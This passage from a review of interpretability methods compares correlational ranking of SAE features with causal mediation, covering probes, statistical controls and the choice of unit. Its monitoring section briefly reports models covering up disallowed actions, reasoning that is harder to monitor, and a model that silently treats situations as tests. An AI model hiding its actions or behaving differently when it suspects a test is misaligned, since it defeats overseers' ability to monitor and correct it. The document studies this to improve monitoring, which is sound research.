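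SAE probes transferred to new requests less well than a linear probe, although they had been expected to do better because a few meaningful features would leave less room for accidental cues. The linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the new requests. Single SAE features couldn't fit even the training data well, and probes with about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse on the new requests. This is partly because the SAE discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction lost 0.002 of AUC on familiar data and 0.048 on new data, so ordinary validation on familiar data would hardly have revealed the problem.

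SAEs did, however, help clean the data used to train the linear probe. In an early version of the data, a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues noticed this by inspecting SAE features and removed such differences before training the final probes. Without that cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the same cue. Smith and colleagues later gave SAE research a lower priority, and the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a broader move from reverse-engineering models to solving practical safety problems.

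These tests changed the inputs and kept the model fixed. Further training can also break an association, because it can change which directions represent a property and how the model produces a behaviour, so a monitor fitted to one version needs retesting on the next. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

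### Monitoring and root-cause analysis

A model's written reasoning is one signal that has already weakened. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to explain fully how models work, now concentrates on nearer-term safety work. Its priorities include monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

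Monitoring requires a measurement of the activations that stays accurate on new inputs and new models and takes little enough compute to run all the time. A reliable correlation is enough for this, and the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues and at DeepMind suggest starting with linear probes.

Root-cause analysis begins after something has gone wrong. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which factors in its context drove its decisions. An association can mislead these investigations. The question-mark feature was an accurate detector on DeepMind's uncleaned data, but an investigator would have been wrong to treat it as the reason a request was harmful. Patel and colleagues' three features could likewise flag an answer as probably wrong without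 showing whether the model lacked the fact or misread the question.

Correlational tools can still help investigators form hypotheses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers then checked their findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompt. If removing the details that make a prompt look like a test changes the model's behaviour, those details helped to cause the original behaviour, even if nobody has found the feature that represents them.

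## What the cases share and what each approach does by default

The eight cases involve different models and behaviours, but in each one researchers had to choose what to compare, which parts of the model to examine, and how to rank and test those parts. For cases with several studies, the table covers the main ones.

| Case | Contrast | Unit | Ranking score | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
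| Gender bias | One word swapped in the prompt | Neurons, attention heads | Indirect effect | Patching | Ten of 144 heads had as much effect as all of them |
| Factual recall | Clean or noisy subject | Layers | Indirect effect | Restoration, weight edits | Tracing a fact did not show where to edit it |
| Agreement | Singular or plural subject | SAE features | Attribution | Mean ablation | About 100 features explained most of Pythia-70M's performance |
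| Misalignment | Two models, or two answers from one model | SAE features | Activation difference, attribution | Steering | More features from the attribution list had an effect |
| Steering | Steered or unsteered run | SAE features | Output score | Steering | Features with high scores steered better |
| Reasoning | Reasoning or web text | SAE features | Cohen's $d$ | Words inserted into the text | A few words activated 45% to 90% of the features |
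| Entities | Known or unknown names | SAE features | Difference in how often a feature is active | Steering, installation, removal | Strong steering worked, but ordinary values had little measurable effect |
| Wrong answers | Right or wrong answers | SAE features | Significant activation differences | Zero ablation | Three features predicted mistakes, but ablating most "pure incorrectness" features in Llama changed almost nothing |

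Only two cases include tests of SAE features at their ordinary values. The agreement features, which came from attribution, passed, while the entity features, which came from a contrast between two sets of names, did not. But agreement was the easier test, and the cases are not a random sample, since several of the studies were designed to check an earlier result. Studies that measured both association and effect for the same features give a more direct comparison.

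### How well association predicts effect

This is easiest to check when the researcher already knows the model's true features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network that compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal then trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the network's activations, and matched each of the 22 features to the dictionary entry with the closest direction, measured by cosine, which involves no intervention. Bal then presented each feature alone to see whether its match responded.

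In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 matches (9%) never activated, compared with 17 of 22 (77%) in the poor one. The abstract describes the 77% as features that passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90. But only about one feature in nine passed in poor SAEs, and the text identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of randomness, 18 features in the poor SAE passed, and 3 of them (17%) never activated. In the good SAE, it was again 2 of 22. With so few features, the difference between 17% and 9% could easily be due to chance.

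All five inactive matches in the repeat run have the same cause. The toy network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learns one entry for both. An SAE value can't be negative, so the entry activates for one feature of the pair and never for the other. The match looks perfect only because the score ignores the sign of the cosine. Among the entries that did activate, a higher cosine went with a more specific ablation effect (correlation 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one).

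In real models, features that respond to a single word come closest to this kind of ground truth. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected such features by how closely each decoder direction resembles the model's input vector for a word. They ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 layers, the score fell significantly more than when they ablated random features with similar activation values.

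A score computed without intervention can therefore predict the direction of an effect, but most of the effects were small. Ablating a feature changed its word's score by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features and 38% of function-word features, but only 13% of ordinary-noun features, which made up half the sample. The way the effect was measured may partly explain this. A feature for "house" is active when the model reads "house", but the score at that position is for "house" as the next word, and "house" is seldom likely to follow itself.

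A researcher with a shortlist also wants to know which of its features matter most. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examined this in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one person gives something to another. Munigety trained a small SAE on 2,000 such sentences and picked ten features whose average activation was much higher when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. Munigety calls the ratio of these two averages selectivity, and it ranged from 5 to 322. Ablating a feature lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.3 to 1.2 when its name was the right answer. More selective features tended to have smaller effects ($r = -0.56$).

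With only ten features, unrelated quantities would give a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. The correlation also weakens to −0.41 when computed from ranks instead of raw values. Munigety writes that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but the paper's table shows that the feature for "Dan", the least selective of the ten, had the third-smallest. The ratio is also a poor measure because it becomes very large whenever the second average is close to zero, however strong the feature normally is. The study gives little evidence that selectivity and effect are inversely related, and no sign that they are positively related.

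Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared more features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2 small's SAE features, and scored each feature's contribution using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. These scores explain the probes' predictions, not GPT-2's output, so they are still measures of association. The researchers then steered GPT-2 with each of 116 features and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

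SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the change and no significant correlation with its direction. The linear probe's plain weights reached only 0.10 for size but 0.41 for direction. The formula for the average SHAP score in a linear probe suggests why:

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the probe's weight for feature $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over 2,000 test reviews, and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. Multiplying the weight by this difference makes the sign of the result close to random too, and the weight's sign is what predicted direction. The failure to predict direction is therefore weak evidence against SHAP scores for individual sentences.

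A feature can also have side effects besides the intended one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features tracked only one property, according to correlational measures. The researchers then steered with the best feature for each value of a property, such as positive sentiment. They calculated a selectivity score by dividing the change in that value's log-probability by the sum of the changes for the values of other properties. The score mostly averaged between 0.25 and 0.33. For a sentiment, the sum covers eight values, so a score of 0.3 means that the average side effect was about 40% as large as the intended effect.

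These side effects aren't evidence against correlational ranking in particular, because Mueller and colleagues chose the steered features by attribution. They also set each feature to five times its maximum, and the side effects might be smaller if each feature stayed within its natural range.

The relationship also depends on which intervention is used to measure the effect. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared attribution scores in Gemma-2-2B with the effects of three interventions. The correlation was 0.84 with exact patching, 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation. The ablation figures are imprecise (a correlation of 0.36 with the reported p-value of 0.01 implies about 50 features), but they suggest that a feature can rank high under one intervention and low under another. A correlational score that agrees well with one intervention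 should therefore not be expected to agree with all three.

So association is useful for choosing a shortlist of features, at least when the score and the effect concern the same word or concept. But a feature's rank within that shortlist is at best a weak guide to the size of its effect.

### Two sets of defaults

Researchers who use the same approach tend to make the same choices, usually without arguing for each one. The table describes common practice, and every row has exceptions.

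| | Correlational ranking | Causal mediation and attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two sets of texts or runs with different labels | Matched prompts and a measure of the output |
| Statistic | Difference of means, Cohen's $d$, AUC or correlation | Indirect effect, or a gradient-based estimate of it |
| Unit | SAE features | Layers, heads and neurons, and more recently SAE features |
| Number kept | A fixed number from the top | Everything above an effect threshold, or enough to reproduce the behaviour |
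| Baseline | The other set of texts | The unedited run, or a run with everything ablated |
| Validation | Reading examples, then steering | Ablating everything outside the selected set |
| Usual claim | "A feature for X" | "The circuit for X" |

A ranking has a top 100 even if no feature in the dictionary has anything to do with the behaviour, so the length of the list is no evidence that a mechanism exists. A fixed threshold on effect size can select no features, but causal studies sometimes set the threshold by rank too. Sarkar and Deka counted a feature as causally active if its attribution was in the top 2%. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that gives 328 for any model, so they got 328 for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They acknowledge this and rely instead on the similar shape of the two models' attribution distributions.

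The two approaches also name features at different stages. Correlational ranking starts from a concept, so a feature has a name such as "reasoning" before anyone tests what it does. Causal mediation starts from an output and produces a list of components, which researchers then interpret. They are less likely to assume the answer this way, but they can still give a component too broad a name. For example, they may call a head that changes "she" to "he" in one set of sentences a "gender bias head", although they tested only those sentences and that pair of words.

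Matched prompts have drawbacks too. They hide any component that has the same value on both prompts, like feature C in the toy example. Many behaviours, such as giving malicious advice, also don't come with pairs of prompts that differ by one word.

### A correlational shortlist followed by a causal test

Many studies combine the approaches by intervening only on the top features of a correlational ranking. The intervention can reject a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour, but it can't recover one that never reached the shortlist. If the shortlist contains a share $R_{\text{list}}$ of the features that matter, and the test detects a share $R_{\text{test}}$ of those it is given, the study finds

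$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{list}} \times R_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose that 50 features out of 100,000 matter and that 10 of them are among the 1,000 on the shortlist. A perfect test would confirm those 10 and reject the other 990. Every feature in the published list would be genuine, but nothing in the results would point to the 40 that are missing. Testing a random sample of 1,000 features left off the shortlist would not help much, because it would have only a one in three chance of including any of the 40.

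Munigety's experiment shows that a shortlist of features can depend on the data used to produce it. When the sentences used names that were absent from the training data, none of the ten selected features was the most active for any new name. Three other features were the most active instead, one of them for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. These features were already in the dictionary but ranked low because they weren't specific to any of the original names. Their activity alone doesn't establish that they affect the answer, but testing only the original shortlist wouldn't show whether they do.

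Researchers can at least detect that something is missing by ablating all the confirmed features together and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. When Munigety ablated the 15 most selective name features, the average logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model was still right on 98% of sentences. Either most of what produces the answer lies elsewhere, or other components compensated. The faithfulness and completeness tests that Marks and colleagues used on their agreement circuits serve the same purpose.

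Using attribution for the shortlist avoids relying on association, because attribution scores every feature by its estimated effect. The list may still have to be long. Sarkar and Deka took 56 of the agreement features that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia-70M and checked how many ranked highly by their own attribution scores. The top 1% of the dictionary contained 24 of them, the top 2% contained 43, and the top 5%, about 1,640 features, contained 55. Since both studies used gradients, they could have missed the same features, for example because of saturation, so the figures may overstate how many important features a list of this length would catch.

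A shortlist also makes it harder to judge the ranking that produced it. All its features have high scores, and the correlation between score and effect is usually weaker within a narrow range of scores. So although Munigety's ten features show no positive correlation, score and effect could still be positively related across the whole dictionary. To measure that relationship, researchers would need to intervene on features from every part of the ranking.

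### Controls that both approaches need

In 2009 researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and a standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The salmon result came from testing thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and searching through an SAE dictionary carries the same risk.

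If a researcher searches 131,000 features that have nothing to do with a behaviour and has only 100 texts, the best of them will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the label. With 1,000 texts it will be about 0.14. (Both figures assume independent features with roughly normal values, which SAE features only approximate.)

The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Researchers sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

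$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keep the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.05$, this holds the expected share of false discoveries to 5% when the tests are independent. If there are 10,000 tests, keeping 100 features requires the hundredth p-value to be no larger than 0.0005. Cho and colleagues applied this correction across all 208 layers in their study of single words.

Correction deals only with chance. Other controls test other explanations for an impressive score or effect.

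| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Inputs that played no part in the selection | The features fit accidents in the original data |
| Random features with similar activity | Any edit of that size would have the same effect |
| Shuffled labels | A search this large would find an equally good feature anyway |
| Random network weights | The pattern comes from the input or the architecture, and not from training |

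The new inputs should differ in the way the claim requires, as when Che and Li tested the agreement features on new nouns. When Munigety reworded the name sentences, the features remained strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Measuring activation alone would not have revealed this drop, so researchers need to repeat both the intervention and the activation measurement on new inputs.

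Random features are a useful control only if they are active, so Cho and colleagues chose ones whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

The random-network control repeats the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the network with new random weights and records a test statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, for each copy. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

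where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the real network and the numerator counts the copies that do at least as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT with 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The input already contains a lot of information about both properties, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. So where a probe does not do significantly better on BERT than on the random copies, its success is no evidence that training put the information there. Those layers may still contain the information, and BERT may still use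 it.

Twenty random copies of the network are enough for one test but not for a search. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 1,000 features the p-value would have to be 0.00005 or less, which takes 19,999 copies. Fewer copies are needed if we record only the best score in each one and compare the real network's best score with those. For SAE features, each copy would also need its own dictionary. Shuffling the labels takes far less computation because it reuses the recorded activations, but it tests only the search and not the role of training.

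Causal studies must meet the same requirements. When researchers measure thousands of effects and average each over a few dozen prompts, the largest is partly due to luck. An intervention can also succeed in a network that has learned nothing, as Makelov and colleagues found when they replaced an MLP's weights with random ones. Sample size matters too. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used all 116 features, the correlations between SHAP and the size of the steering effect remained significant after correction, but none did when they drew 20 at a time.

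### Calls for stricter claims

Controls can show that a result is real without showing that it supports the claim made about it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy and uses refusal as an example. If an activation at some layer predicts refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that the change had an effect on the prompts they tested. The third level concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular jailbreak if the activation had been different.

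Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often make claims at a higher level than their evidence supports. They want researchers to state, in each study, the quantity they aim to estimate, the interventions they rely on, and the other explanations that would fit the same evidence.

An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why the last item matters. A model copies its input $x$ (0 or 1) into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A proposed circuit keeps some components and sets the rest to zero.

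| | Output for $x = 1$ | For $x = 1$ with A set to 0 | For $x = 0$ with A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the model perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone, which are equally small. Only the runs that change one component at a time show that both components belong in the explanation. A study that tests only faithfulness could therefore report either of the smaller circuits, and a second study could report the other.

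Lin and Liu propose a rule for reporting such gaps. A paper that makes a causal claim should say so in its abstract, name the strategy that justifies the claim, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions were false. They take the idea from economics, where researchers who claim that a policy had an effect must state the assumptions under which their data support the claim.

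Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers offer a good test score in place of these assumptions. In their close reading of ten papers, they judged that five did this outright and three did it in part. Six of the ten discussed some of their assumptions, but not in a dedicated section. Their wider audit found no dedicated section on assumptions in 30 papers, but it relied on titles and abstracts. Its two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions, which is not much better than chance ($\kappa = 0.26$). Lin and Liu read the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding scheme would produce it too.

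The comparison with economics is also imperfect. Economists need strong assumptions largely because they can't rerun history, but researchers can rerun a language model with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues call claims of this kind "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems too strong for interventions anyone with the weights can perform. The difficult assumptions are about how to interpret an edit, such as whether the edited direction is the model's representation of refusal and whether the edit opened a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

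Disclosure could also become a formality. A standard paragraph stating that "patching activates no dormant pathway" would satisfy part of the rule without making the claim any more reliable, so testing at least one assumption matters more than listing them. Some work doesn't need to do either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, and a monitor needs only a measured error rate on the inputs where people will use it.

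### The choice of unit

Both approaches depend on choosing the right units to rank. According to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that choice depends on a study's purpose. Layers and attention heads are parts of the model and few enough to test one by one, but each may do several jobs. SAE features are easier to interpret, but they come from a second network, and another dictionary would give different ones. Arora and colleagues showed that inner MLP neurons can give circuits about as small as SAE features do, without a second network.

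Lin and Liu cite a finding by Leask and co-authors that about a third of the features in a larger SAE capture information missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The choice of dictionary can change causal results too. Cho and colleagues ablated single-word features from two kinds of SAE in the same model, Gemma-3-1B. The effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one kind and in 18 of 25 with the other. The dictionaries differ in several aspects of their training, so the study doesn't show which difference matters, but it does show that the causal role of "the feature for this word" depends on the dictionary it came from.

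Dictionary size also matters. Sarkar and Deka compared SAEs with between 16,384 and about a million features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The number of features that were ever active, excluding very rare ones, grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number above a fixed attribution threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The share of active features above the threshold therefore fell from 2.1% to 0.6%, so an active feature picked at random from the larger dictionary is less likely to be important.

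They interpret this as a limit on how many directions in the layer affect the output. Splitting could also explain it. If one feature with an effect of 1 becomes ten features with an effect of 0.1 each, and the threshold is 0.2, the count falls from one to zero although the model hasn't changed. The count did fall at one intermediate size, and Sarkar and Deka attribute that drop to splitting. Splitting seems to be common. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments with known properties, the gains from adding features to a probe leveled off only at ten or more features per concept.

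Results for larger units can also generalise better to new inputs. When Munigety reworded the name sentences, patching one attention head still recovered 0.96 of the difference between the two runs, compared with 1.02 before, while the average effect of ablating a feature fell by half. Patching and ablation are different tests, so the two changes aren't strictly comparable. But the head explains less about the behaviour, since knowing that it carries the answer doesn't show how the model represents the name.

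Testing units of several sizes at the same place helps to tell whether the location or the unit was badly chosen. Che and Li, for example, copied the whole activation as well as the known-entity feature. The feature had almost no effect on accuracy, so if they had tested it alone, they could not have told whether that layer and token carried anything useful.
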